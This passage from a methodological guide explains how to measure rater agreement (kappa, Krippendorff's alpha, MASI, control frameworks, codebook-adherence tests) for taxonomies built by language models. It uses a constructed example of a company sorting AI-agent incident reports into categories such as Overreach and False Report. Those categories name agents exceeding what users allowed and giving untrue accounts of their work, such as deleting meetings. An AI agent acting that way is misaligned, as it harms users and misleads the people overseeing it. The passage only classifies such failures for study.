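Another solution is to compare the whole sets of categories and give partial credit. Suppose one run files the deleted calendar meetings under both Misread Instruction and False Report, and another files them under False Report alone. These answers aren't the same, but they aren't completely different either. The computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau devised a measure called MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items) for such cases. It works like this:

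1. Divide the number of categories that both raters chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Here that is 1/2.
2. Multiply by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one set contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and by 0 if they have nothing in common. Here one set contains the other, so the result is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.
3. Subtract the result from 1 to get a distance, in this case 0.67.

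If the second run had instead produced Overreach and False Report, the distance would be 1 − (1/3 × 1/3), or 0.89. To use MASI with alpha, the tester averages these distances over pairs of answers to the same case for Do, and over pairs from the whole pool for De. Other fractions could be used in the second step, and other distances would give other results, so the tester should report which distance was used along with the score. *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* also offers software for a version of alpha meant for cases with several values.

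### Levels and unused categories

A taxonomy needs an agreement score for each level. Landis and Koch calculated a kappa of 0.21 for the neurologists with all four grades, and 0.41 after combining "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful". The neurologists were somewhat better at separating likely cases from unlikely ones than at choosing the exact grade.

If the company's framework grouped Misread Instruction and Lost Thread under the heading Task Failures, and Overreach and False Report under Trust Failures, the two runs would choose the same heading for 96 reports, with a kappa of 0.92. Among the 44 reports that both runs put under Trust Failures, kappa for the choice between the two narrower categories is 0.81. Among the 52 that both put under Task Failures, it is only 0.33, with a wide interval of about 0.06 to 0.59. The runs therefore apply the headings and the Trust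 Failures categories consistently, but they apply the Task Failures categories less consistently, a difference that the overall kappa of 0.66 doesn't show.

Some researchers set different minimums for agreement at different levels of a category hierarchy. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required a kappa of at least 0.90 for its 25 upper categories and at least 0.60 for the 220 below them.

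The tester should also report the share of categories that raters used. If raters put every report into five of a model's 20 categories, the share is 25%. Even if agreement is excellent, the test provides no evidence about the other 15. An unused category may still be useful, because a kind of failure that accounts for 1% of incidents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 reports. A failure that common would almost certainly appear in a sample of 1,000, so a category that is still empty by then needs another explanation.

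In the constructed example, the model used all four named categories across its runs but never chose "None of these". Either the four categories cover everything in the sample, or the model avoids "None of these" even when it applies. The ten invented reports that fit no category can help show which explanation is right.

### Testing whether a rater is guessing

*LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023), an early study of models as raters, included a test that doesn't need a second rater. The idea is that a model that doesn't understand a category will guess, and its guesses will be spread evenly over the available answers. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used a binomial test to check whether the share of "yes" answers differed from 50%. For questions with several categories, they used a chi-squared test to check whether the answers were spread unevenly.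 If the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level, they treated the answers as possibly random.

They tried this with GPT-3.5, now long out of date, on 100 of Donald Trump's tweets and 13 yes-or-no categories. Four categories failed: hashtags, @ signs, words in capitals, and mentions of an individual. The model's agreement with human coders was also much lower for these four, with AC1 between 0.18 and 0.58, compared with at least 0.76 for the other nine. In one case, the model reported a hashtag in a tweet that had none. The "individual" category failed because the model counted any group of people, such as a political party, as a mention of individuals, not because it was guessing.

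Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the test also rejects good answers that happen to be evenly divided. Two categories in a set of reports on Ukrainian water quality failed the test, although the model's explanations seemed largely valid. The same would happen to run 1 in the constructed example, which put 32, 28, 22 and 18 reports in the four categories. A chi-squared test against 25 in each would give a p-value of 0.20, so the run would fail even though it agreed with run 2 on 75 reports.

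A pass isn't very informative either. A model that always answers "no" will pass, and so will one that answers "yes" at random 20% of the time, given enough cases. The test uses only the totals, not which case got which answer.

With a second run, the company can directly test whether agreement is better than chance. The kappa of 0.66 is about 11 standard errors above zero, which rules out guessing. But agreement can be well above chance and still be low. The University of York notes describe ten analysts who classified 40 statements from family discussions as coming from an "adult", a "parent" or a "child". Their kappa was nearly 20 standard errors above zero, but it was only 0.43.

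### What counts as a good score

The most familiar labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

Landis and Koch introduced their divisions so they could discuss the neurologists in consistent terms, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" at the time. Others have since used the same numbers with different labels. The constructed kappa of 0.66 is "substantial" in Landis and Koch's table, "good" in the York notes, and "moderate" in UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025). The labels also don't carry over to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them for AC1, which often gives a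 higher number for the same answers.

Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. His textbook *Content Analysis* recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. He adopted these limits from a policy he had followed with Marten Brouwer and other colleagues in a 1969 study of television violence. They too are a working rule, and he didn't derive them by calculating how much error a conclusion can tolerate.

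In the constructed example, alpha is 0.663 to three decimal places, so the framework just misses the lower limit. If the runs had agreed on one more report, both choosing Misread Instruction instead of splitting between it and Lost Thread, alpha would have been 0.676 and the framework would have passed. The interval for kappa runs from 0.55 to 0.78, so the company can't be sure whether the framework meets the limit.

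The level of agreement needed depends on how the ratings will be used, as the University of York notes point out. If the company wants a rough monthly count of each kind of failure, it can probably tolerate some disagreement, provided the errors aren't biased towards one category. If it plans to withdraw an agent after a single False Report, it needs much better agreement on that category, and the overall coefficient matters less. It should choose the standard before anyone sees the score, for the same reason that it freezes the codebook.

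### Whether agreement is the right standard

Some researchers reject agreement as a standard for interpretive work. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke distinguish three families of thematic analysis. In "coding reliability" approaches, several people apply a codebook independently and measure how often they agree. "Codebook" approaches also use a structured set of codes but don't usually treat agreement as a measure of quality. In "reflexive" analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, the researcher rereads the material, codes it without a codebook, and arrives at themes only at the end.

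They object that reflexive analysis has no single correct coding for two people to converge on. A passage's meaning depends on its context and on who interprets it, and the researcher's perspective is a resource for the analysis, so researchers have no reason to try to remove it. They call measuring reliability in such work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They also doubt that themes written before the analysis can be much more than topic summaries.

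Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, add that measuring agreement puts reliability ahead of validity, and that discussing codes until the team reaches a consensus can be more rigorous. For example, if the company made a rule to choose Lost Thread whenever a report contains a list of steps, agreement would probably rise. But the rule would also include reports in which the agent misunderstood one of the steps, so the category would no longer match its definition.

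Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe (2020) reply to this kind of objection in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*. They argue that measuring agreement can make coding more systematic and transparent, encourage a team to discuss and question its interpretations, and help convince outsiders that the analysis is trustworthy. None of these benefits requires believing that a text has one true reading. In *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, which follows this advice, two of the researchers coded the same interviews and used the agreement statistics mainly to prompt discussion. For one set of codes, they had 97.85% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.41.

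This reply works best for teams that want to share an interpretation. Braun and Clarke seem right that a lone researcher's reading isn't worse just because a second person would have read the material differently, and the reply doesn't show otherwise. But their objection doesn't apply to the company's test. They want each kind of analysis to meet its own standards, and the company is using its framework to count incidents. A count of False Reports is of little use if it depends on who did the sorting.

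Low agreement is harder to judge when someone asks a model for themes in a set of interviews and presents them as an interpretation. It wouldn't be enough to dismiss the themes. But reflexive analysis gets its authority from a researcher who has spent a long time with the material and is willing to examine their own assumptions. When a model lists categories from general knowledge, without reading any cases, nobody has done that work, so calling the list interpretive doesn't excuse a low score.

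## Judging the score against human-made and deliberately empty frameworks

The two runs in the constructed example had a kappa of 0.66. That score alone doesn't show whether incident reports are so hard to sort that no framework would do much better, or so easy that almost any four categories would do as well.

The company can find out which is closer to the truth by having the same raters sort the same reports with other frameworks. A framework made by somebody who knows the incidents well shows what careful human work can achieve with this material, while a deliberately empty one shows how much agreement comes from clear instructions alone. Researchers have compared model-made frameworks with human-made ones on a fairly large scale, mostly with models as the raters.

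### Building rival taxonomies from the same cases

Nakashima and colleagues looked for recent software-engineering papers whose authors had built a taxonomy by hand and published the cases behind it. They started with 9,456 search results and ended with seven papers containing eight taxonomies, each based on 81 to 1,946 cases. They gave the same cases to five models, and each model built one taxonomy with TnT-LLM and another with CLIMB.

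*TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first of these methods, in which the model revises its categories after each batch of case summaries. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) uses a version in which the model also scores the taxonomy at each revision, and the process stops after three rounds without improvement. The original method produces only one level of categories, so Nakashima and colleagues ran it repeatedly. The model made the top categories, sorted the cases into them, and then made narrower categories within each.

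*Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) introduced CLIMB, a method designed for job advertisements. One model names the groups of similar cases and suggests broader headings. A second model then checks the headings for mistakes, such as a missing category or one that appears under two headings, and sends the draft back until it finds none. CLIMB is cheaper than TnT-LLM because it needs far fewer model calls. In the software study, a CLIMB taxonomy cost between $0.13 and $0.96 on average, depending on the model, compared with $1.09 to $27.34 for TnT-LLM.

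A framework with fewer categories is usually easier to apply, so Nakashima and colleagues set both methods to match the researchers' taxonomy in size and number of levels. Three of the five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) then acted as raters. Each received a taxonomy and a case, and chose the most specific category that fitted, without seeing the others' answers.

### How the model-made taxonomies scored

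The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at the deepest level of each taxonomy. The figures for TnT-LLM and CLIMB are averages over the five models that built taxonomies.

| Cases | Researchers' deepest categories | TnT-LLM | CLIMB | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent results from code-checking tools | 6 | 0.835 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Errors in AI-written code (semantic) | 13 | 0.435 | 0.348 | 0.567 |
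| Errors in AI-written code (syntactic) | 14 | 0.489 | 0.339 | 0.430 |
| Unreliable software builds | 29 | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Problems in quantum software | 69 | 0.372 | 0.469 | 0.429 |
| Issues with fairness-checking software | 10 | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.613 |
| App bugs that defy common sense | 23 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.640 |
| Bugs in object-oriented C++ features | 17 | 0.605 | 0.469 | 0.663 |

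Across all eight datasets, the researchers' taxonomies averaged 0.585. TnT-LLM averaged between 0.567 and 0.647, depending on which model used it, and CLIMB between 0.489 and 0.586. TnT-LLM scored higher than the researchers' taxonomies on four datasets and lower on the other four. On this measure, TnT-LLM's taxonomies were about as usable as those that specialists had built by hand and published in leading journals and conferences, and CLIMB's were somewhat less usable.

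Scores varied more with the material than with the method. The researchers' own scores ranged from 0.429 to 0.777, a much wider gap than the one between their average and either method's. A company's score of 0.66 would look very good next to the quantum software results but rather poor next to the results for code-checking tools. Seven of the eight human-made taxonomies also fall below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. A framework can therefore miss the limit and still be typical of published work, though this doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

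### Where agreement was weakest

Agreement usually fell at deeper levels. For TnT-LLM, it fell on all seven datasets that had more than one level. On the quantum software problems, which had four levels, it fell from 0.469 at the top to 0.464, 0.425 and 0.372. Some decline is almost inevitable, because raters who choose different top categories can't choose the same narrow one. But chance agreement also falls as the number of categories grows, so alpha can occasionally rise, as it did with both of the researchers' taxonomies of code errors.

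TnT-LLM also made the quantum taxonomy much too large. The researchers' version had 92 categories, counting every level, and CLIMB's had about 83. TnT-LLM's had about 307, even though the model had instructions to match the researchers' structure. Some of its narrow distinctions were redundant, which may be why raters had trouble choosing between them.

Raters also agreed less when the answer wasn't explicit in the text. The topic is usually explicit in issues about fairness-checking software, and agreement on those was fairly high. For errors in AI-written code, raters had to work out what went wrong from the code, and every framework did poorly. Finding out why an unreliable build failed also takes some inference, but TnT-LLM scored 0.698 on those cases, perhaps because each included a log that often contained an explicit error message.

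One of those builds failed because a connection to a download server timed out. The researchers had a category called "Timeout Issues", and TnT-LLM had "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors". All three raters chose these categories. CLIMB had both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the raters split between them. CLIMB is prone to such duplicates because it groups cases by how similar their text is. Two logs with the same cause can look different, so they may end up in separate groups, which the model then names as separate categories.

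### Reading scores compared with sorting scores

Anyone who had read both names for network failures would probably have noticed the overlap, but the models' reading scores only weakly predicted agreement. The best predictor was little overlap between categories, with a rank correlation of 0.313, followed by balance between branches, consistent terminology and unambiguous categories, at 0.275 to 0.292. Good coverage of the subject had no detectable relationship with agreement.

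CLIMB shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Its taxonomies were rated almost one point lower in quality than the researchers' taxonomies, on average, on a five-point scale, but their alpha was only about 0.05 lower.

Readers' judgments of a taxonomy may be noisy. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) had two people judge samples of 100 items from taxonomies of privacy complaints. Their kappa was 0.351 on whether a narrower category belonged under its heading, 0.250 on whether neighbouring categories were equally specific, and 0.189 on whether a category was new. If readers can't agree about a taxonomy's quality, their scores can't predict much else. The two people who checked the quality scores for Nakashima and colleagues had higher agreement, between 0.399 and 0.757, although they used a relative of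 Gwet's AC1 rather than kappa.

Structural similarity to the researchers' taxonomy predicted agreement better, with a correlation of 0.461. This may be because some material has such obvious divisions that experts and models find the same ones and raters apply them easily, so the correlation doesn't show that copying the experts' structure makes a framework easier to use. The code-checking dataset had both the most similar structures and the highest agreement.

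### Testing on new cases

The raters in this study sorted the same cases that were used to build the taxonomies, both human-made and AI-made. That made the comparison reasonably even, but all the scores may be higher than they would be on new cases. The raters were all models, so the 0.585 measures how well three models agreed when they used the researchers' categories, not how well the researchers agreed with each other.

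Li and colleagues had earlier tested CLIMB on unseen cases. They collected job advertisements from Palestine, Botswana and the United States, built taxonomies from 90% of each set, and had three models sort the remaining 10%. For a human-made comparison, they used ESCO, the European Commission's classification of occupations. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

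Kappa on the Palestinian advertisements was 0.73 for CLIMB, 0.59 for TnT-LLM and 0.46 for ESCO. On the Botswanan ones, it was 0.63 for CLIMB, 0.42 for TnT-LLM and 0.56 for ESCO. On the American ones, it was 0.54 for CLIMB, 0.62 for TnT-LLM and 0.46 for ESCO. CLIMB therefore beat ESCO, the human-made framework, on new cases from all three countries.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the frameworks were very different sizes. ESCO offered raters 1,760 specific occupations, while CLIMB offered 91 for Palestine, 277 for Botswana and 671 for the United States. The effect of size is visible within CLIMB's own American taxonomy, where kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.67 when Li and colleagues counted agreement at a higher level with 190 categories. ESCO's authors also wanted it to work in any country, whereas CLIMB built each taxonomy from local advertisements. (The one for Botswana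 included diamond grading and safari guides.)

TnT-LLM's American score has a different problem. Its raters put about a fifth of the advertisements under "Other", compared with less than 3% for CLIMB, and a framework that leaves out that many cases shouldn't get much credit for agreement.

### A model's own codebook and somebody else's

Neither study shows whether a model has an advantage with categories it invented. It might, because the associations that led it to choose a category's name could also help it recognise cases that belong in that category. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) tested this more directly.

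The study used 668 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer at one organisation, on six themes including AI training and employee engagement. The answers were divided into 13,166 short passages. For each theme, eight models from five companies each read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook, for a total of 48.

Each model then sorted all the passages three times under each of two conditions. In the own condition, it used the codebook it had written. In the shared condition, every model used the codebook by Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers had chosen as the reference before any model wrote anything. When models use different codebooks, a difference in consistency could come from either the codebook or the model, so the shared condition keeps the codebook the same and varies only the model. The two conditions were identical for Opus, so there were 270 coding runs rather than 288.

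Because a passage could have several codes, Tamme and colleagues measured agreement using alpha with MASI, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers. Each model was quite consistent with itself on the models' own codebooks, with agreement averaging between 0.76 and 0.92. Different models often applied the shared codebook differently, and agreement between them was about 0.69.

The models had no advantage with their own codebooks. Excluding Opus, the average difference between the two conditions was −0.008, and five of the seven models were slightly more consistent with Opus's codebook than with their own. GPT-4.1's codebooks averaged 15 codes and Opus's averaged 22, but GPT-4.1's alpha was nearly the same with its own (0.837) as with Opus's (0.838). Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model in both conditions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the least. Within-model agreement seems to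 depend more on which model does the sorting than on whose categories it uses.

If this holds elsewhere, a model's high score on its own framework is weak evidence that the framework is good. The company could check by having the model apply a codebook from another source. If its kappa between runs is again around 0.66, the score probably reflects how consistently the model rates. If kappa rises to 0.85, the original categories are the more likely problem.

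The company's score of 0.66 is higher than the average for human-made taxonomies in the software study, but that study compared different models, while the company compared two runs of the same model. Runs of the same model usually agree more, and 0.66 is low compared with the range of 0.76 to 0.92 for repeated runs. That range is the better comparison, even though the company's measure differs in allowing only one category per report and giving no partial credit.

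### How much weight the codebook comparison can bear

Tamme and colleagues acknowledge several limits, some of them important here. The codebook included its author's name, so a model could see whether it was using its own. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, and the shared ones all came from Opus, so other shared codebooks might have given a different result.

The models' settings also varied. In a small check on 60 passages, Gemini's alpha was 0.760 with its default amount of reasoning and 0.815 with less. That gap is larger than any of the seven differences between own and shared codebooks. A real advantage of about 0.02 for a model's own codebook could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one probably would not have, since the biggest difference in that direction was 0.018.

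When the models used their own codebooks, they left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages without any code. Two runs that both left a passage blank were counted as agreeing, even when the model had failed to return an answer. High alphas may therefore partly reflect agreement about what to ignore. Some of the passages also came from the interviews the models had used to write the codebooks. These made up 13% of the interviews overall but nearly half in the smallest theme.

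Agreement between models from different companies averaged about 0.68, compared with 0.71 among the four from Anthropic. Related models may share some habits, or Anthropic's models may apply a codebook more easily when an Anthropic model wrote it. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

No people sorted the interviews, so the study can't show whether any codebook was right. Tamme and colleagues state that they measured reliability, not validity. The organisation owns the interviews and the researchers haven't released them, so the result is hard for others to check.

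### Doctors and psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatry has a long record of people applying human-made categories. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. Before its fifth edition came out, Regier, Narrow and colleagues tested the draft categories at 11 academic centres (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way and recorded their diagnoses without knowing what any earlier clinician had decided. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

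The trials produced a kappa for each diagnosis. These are some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
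| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | −0.004 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

Major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, even though it is one of the most familiar diagnoses in medicine and its definition hadn't changed since the previous edition. Clinicians gave the diagnosis to between 19% and 37% of patients, depending on the site, so rarity doesn't explain the low kappa. Regier and colleagues point to how varied these patients are and how often they have other disorders as well. For example, one clinician might diagnose a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress, while another diagnoses only post-traumatic stress because they think it explains all the symptoms. The company has a similar problem classifying reports of agents that misread an instruction and then gave a false account, which is why its codebook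 has a priority rule.

Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was a new proposal for DSM-5, and clinicians couldn't reliably separate it from depression or anxiety. *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, in Psychiatric News, reported that it was one of three diagnoses with unacceptable agreement, and that the manual's developers had since substantially revised or stopped proposing all three. Agreement was only one factor in whether a category survived. Depression stayed in the manual, and it had decades of research and clinical use behind it that a list newly written by a model lacks.

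The trials were harder than sorting written reports, because a patient may describe things differently to a second clinician a week later. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* by having 1,038 doctors in 19 countries read written cases and choose from 30 common diagnoses. Each doctor read one or two of the nine cases, and everyone who read a case got the same information, apart from translation and small local changes. Alpha was still 0.48, and two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. More experienced doctors didn't agree significantly more than others.

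The average combines cases with very different levels of agreement. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors chose the same diagnosis. For one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues didn't tell the doctors to work through the official criteria, so the study tests how doctors normally use the categories, not how well they can follow a codebook. Stricter instructions might have raised the score.

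Psychiatrists have also changed what they count as a good kappa. Boberg and colleagues point out that in the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 trials described 0.40 to 0.59 as "good". The company's 0.66 would fail the older standard but count as "very good" under the newer one.

### A rule with no substance

Human-made frameworks show what is normal, but not how little a framework needs to get a high score. To learn that, the company needs controls, which are frameworks it knows are useless.

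The simplest control is a rule about a surface feature of the text. The company could sort its reports by the first letter of the first word, using four ranges of the alphabet as categories. If it chooses ranges that make the groups about the same size as those in the real framework, chance agreement will be similar. Two competent raters might disagree about one report in 100, for a kappa of about 0.99.

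Categories based on one letter of each report would be reliable but would reveal nothing about why agents fail. Chance correction doesn't catch this, because it only accounts for the agreement expected from raters who ignore the reports, and these raters did use one letter of each.

This control also checks the raters. If two runs get only 0.80 on the first-letter rule, the categories are very unlikely to be the cause. The software may have cut off some answers or matched them to the wrong reports, or the model may be bad at the task. For example, the GPT-3.5 model that Chew and colleagues tested reported a hashtag in a tweet that had none. Either way, the tester should fix the problem before blaming the real framework for disagreement.

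### Frameworks built from scrambled cases

A second kind of control looks much more like a real framework. The tester scrambles the cases so that they no longer have the structure that the framework is supposed to describe, then asks the model for a framework anyway. For incident reports, it could work like this:

1. Divide each report into what the user asked for, what the agent did, and what the agent said about it.
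2. Shuffle each part separately, so that a scrambled report combines a request from one incident with an action from another and an account from a third.
3. Have the model build a framework from the scrambled reports, using the same instructions and the same number of categories as for the real ones.
4. Turn it into a codebook in the same way, and have the same raters use it to sort a fresh set of real reports.

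If a person improved the real codebook by hand, the scrambled one needs the same attention. Otherwise the test would partly measure the editing.

Shuffling a report keeps its vocabulary but breaks the connections between its parts. Raters need those connections to apply Overreach, which compares what the agent did with what the user allowed, and False Report, which compares what the agent did with what it claimed. If frameworks from real reports get clearly higher agreement than those from scrambled reports, the model probably found something useful in how the parts fit together.

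If the scores are about the same, the model may have ignored the connections in both sets and grouped reports by vocabulary. Or it may have noticed that the scrambled reports made no sense and relied on its general knowledge of how software fails, in which case the control isn't empty. Either way, the agreement score is not evidence that the categories came from the reports, though the categories could still be right.

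The tester needs several scrambled frameworks, because any single one might be unusually good or bad. With 19, a real framework that was no better than the controls would have only a one-in-20 chance of scoring highest. At CLIMB's prices, building 19 taxonomies would cost less than $20, although sorting the cases with all of them would cost more.

Nakashima, Li, Tamme and their colleagues included neither kind of control. Their results show that model-made frameworks can do about as well as human-made ones when models do the rating, but not how much better either would do than a framework built from nonsense. If scrambled cases also produced an alpha of about 0.6, the alphas of 0.585 for the researchers and 0.603 for TnT-LLM would be much less reassuring.

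### Controls for a framework that never had cases

Scrambling doesn't suit the company's framework, because the model wrote it without seeing any reports. A better control would be a scheme that reads well but nobody believes. For example, the company could ask the model to write a codebook that sorts the failures by the four temperaments of ancient medicine: sanguine agents are careless, choleric agents are hasty, melancholic agents are too cautious and phlegmatic agents are slow to act.

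For the human-made comparison, the manager who handles the incidents could write down four causes of failure. Suppose two runs of the model then sort the 100 reports with each framework, and that chance agreement is about 26% every time. These results are invented:

| Framework | Reports on which the runs agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First letter of the report | 99 | 0.99 |
| The manager's four causes | 79 | 0.72 |
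| The model's four failures | 75 | 0.66 |
| The four temperaments | 63 | 0.50 |

The model's framework does nearly as well as the manager's, and a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance with 100 reports. The temperaments' score of 0.50 is more worrying. They have some content, because "hasty" describes some of the agents that overstepped their instructions, and two runs of one model will tend to share an idea of what haste looks like. It is hard to write a definition in ordinary words that doesn't pick up some difference between cases. This makes the control demanding but also realistic, since confabulated categories would have the same advantage.

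The model's framework has a kappa 0.16 higher than that of the temperaments. If we treat the two kappas as independent, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.33, so the company can't quite rule out that its framework is no more reliable than the temperaments. With 200 reports and the same kappas, the interval would be 0.04 to 0.28.

The two kappas aren't independent, because both come from the same reports. A more accurate method is to draw 100 reports at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then calculate both kappas for that sample and record the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the difference that takes into account that some reports are hard to sort with any framework.

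## Checking that definitions, not category names, decide the answers

In the constructed example, the model's four failures had a higher kappa than the four temperaments. Part of that difference may come from the category names. Two runs that sorted the reports by the everyday meanings of "Overreach" and "Lost Thread" would often agree, even if neither used the codebook.

Definition adherence means following the written definition of a category rather than the everyday meaning of its name. Ordinary sorting rarely shows which one a rater is following, because both usually lead to the same answer. The answers differ in the codebook's example of an agent that sends minutes meant for "the team" only to the people who attended. The codebook puts this case under Misread Instruction because the agent misunderstood who "the team" was, but a rater going by the names might choose Lost Thread because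 the agent left people out.

When one model writes both the category names and the definitions, the two probably match quite well at first. The match gets worse as people edit the codebook. For example, a reader couldn't infer from the four names the company's rule that an untrue account takes priority over every other failure.

Names can also mislead in established research. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith compare two projects that define "protest" differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not. A model that relied on the word "protest" alone would apply the same category for both projects.

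### Seven tests for a codebook

Halterman and Keith propose seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Political Analysis* in 2026.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen | Needs correct answers in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Has the model sort documents as usual | Every answer is a label from the codebook | No |
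| 2. Definition recovery | Gives the model a definition, word for word, to label | The model returns that definition's label | No |
| 3. Example recovery | Gives the model the codebook's own examples to label | The model returns the labels in the codebook | No |
| 4. Category order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | The answers stay the same | No |
| 5. Exclusion word | Adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if a certain word appears | The model rejects the category only when the rule and the word are both present | Yes |
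| 6. Neutral labels | Replaces the names with labels such as LABEL_1 | The answers are still correct | Yes |
| 7. Swapped labels | Puts each name on a different definition | The answers follow the definitions | Yes |

In the fifth test, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tried all four combinations of original and modified codebooks and documents, and a model had to get all four right to pass.

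The tests covered four small open models, which anyone can download, and used a codebook for 12 types of political violence in Pakistan. Three of the models did well on the first three tests, which need little more than matching identical text. The order of the categories affected all four models' answers. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-8B went on to the last three tests. Both did poorly on the exclusion test and were less accurate with neutral or swapped labels than with the original ones.

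Other results from the paper suggest that the definitions had limited influence. In one comparison, Mistral-7B was more accurate with the labels alone than with definitions added. It also labelled a party's statement in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

### Moving definitions to different names

A low score on the swapped-label test shows that a model didn't follow the definitions, but not what it did instead. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded both. They moved every definition in a codebook, unchanged, to a different category name. Suppose the definition of a riot now appears under "Terrorism". A model that reads about a riot and answers "Terrorism" has followed the definition, while one that answers "Riot" has kept the original pairing.

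The team used three political datasets: news articles about American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral-7B sorted 1,000 documents from each dataset under ten rearrangements of the definitions. The last column below shows how often a model picking labels at random would match the moved definition.

| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original pairing | Chose another label | No valid answer | Definition match from random picks |
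|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests (8 categories) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the moved definitions about as often as random picks would have, but the definitions still affected its answers. Given only a list of labels, it had an F1 score of about 0.44 on the reports from Pakistan. If the definitions had no influence, moving them should have left its answers at about that level, but it kept the original pairing only 21% of the time. Most of its answers matched neither the old pairing nor the new one, so the conflict between labels and definitions seems to have disrupted its classification.

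Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of Mistral-7B, followed the moved definitions in 24.5% of cases on the American protests, 24.5% on the violence in Pakistan and 0% on the manifestos. It kept the original pairing in 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5% of cases, respectively. These figures come from only 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement, which can be unrepresentative. Mistral-7B's rate of following definitions on the reports from Pakistan had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across ten rearrangements.

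Mishra and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on human-labeled examples. With the original codebooks, it made Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on all three datasets. With the rearranged codebooks, it made both models keep the original pairing more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the American protests and rose clearly in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2.0 points. Fine-tuning therefore made the models more accurate without generally making them better at following the definitions.

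Relabeled examples had a much larger effect. In this experiment, the model received the codebook and 8 to 20 labeled documents similar to the one it had to sort. When every definition had moved but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 score for following the new pairing was between 0.021 and 0.025. When the examples were relabeled to match the moved definitions, the score rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. The model could use a familiar name in a new sense, but it learned to do so much more readily from examples than from definitions.

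A model that does well with such examples may be using the codebook very little. For the manifestos and the reports from Pakistan, the team tried giving each document the most common label among its examples, without using the model. This produced 74% to 93% of the improvement gained from the examples. The company in the constructed example has no correctly labeled reports to supply as examples, so its raters depend more on the codebook.

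### When familiar names matter less

Swapped labels make names conflict with definitions, whereas neutral labels only remove the names, which can be fairly harmless. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B codes such as L001 in place of category names. This made little difference with a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or just describes events. With the codebook for violence in Pakistan, however, the "Other" category had a lower F1 score without its name.

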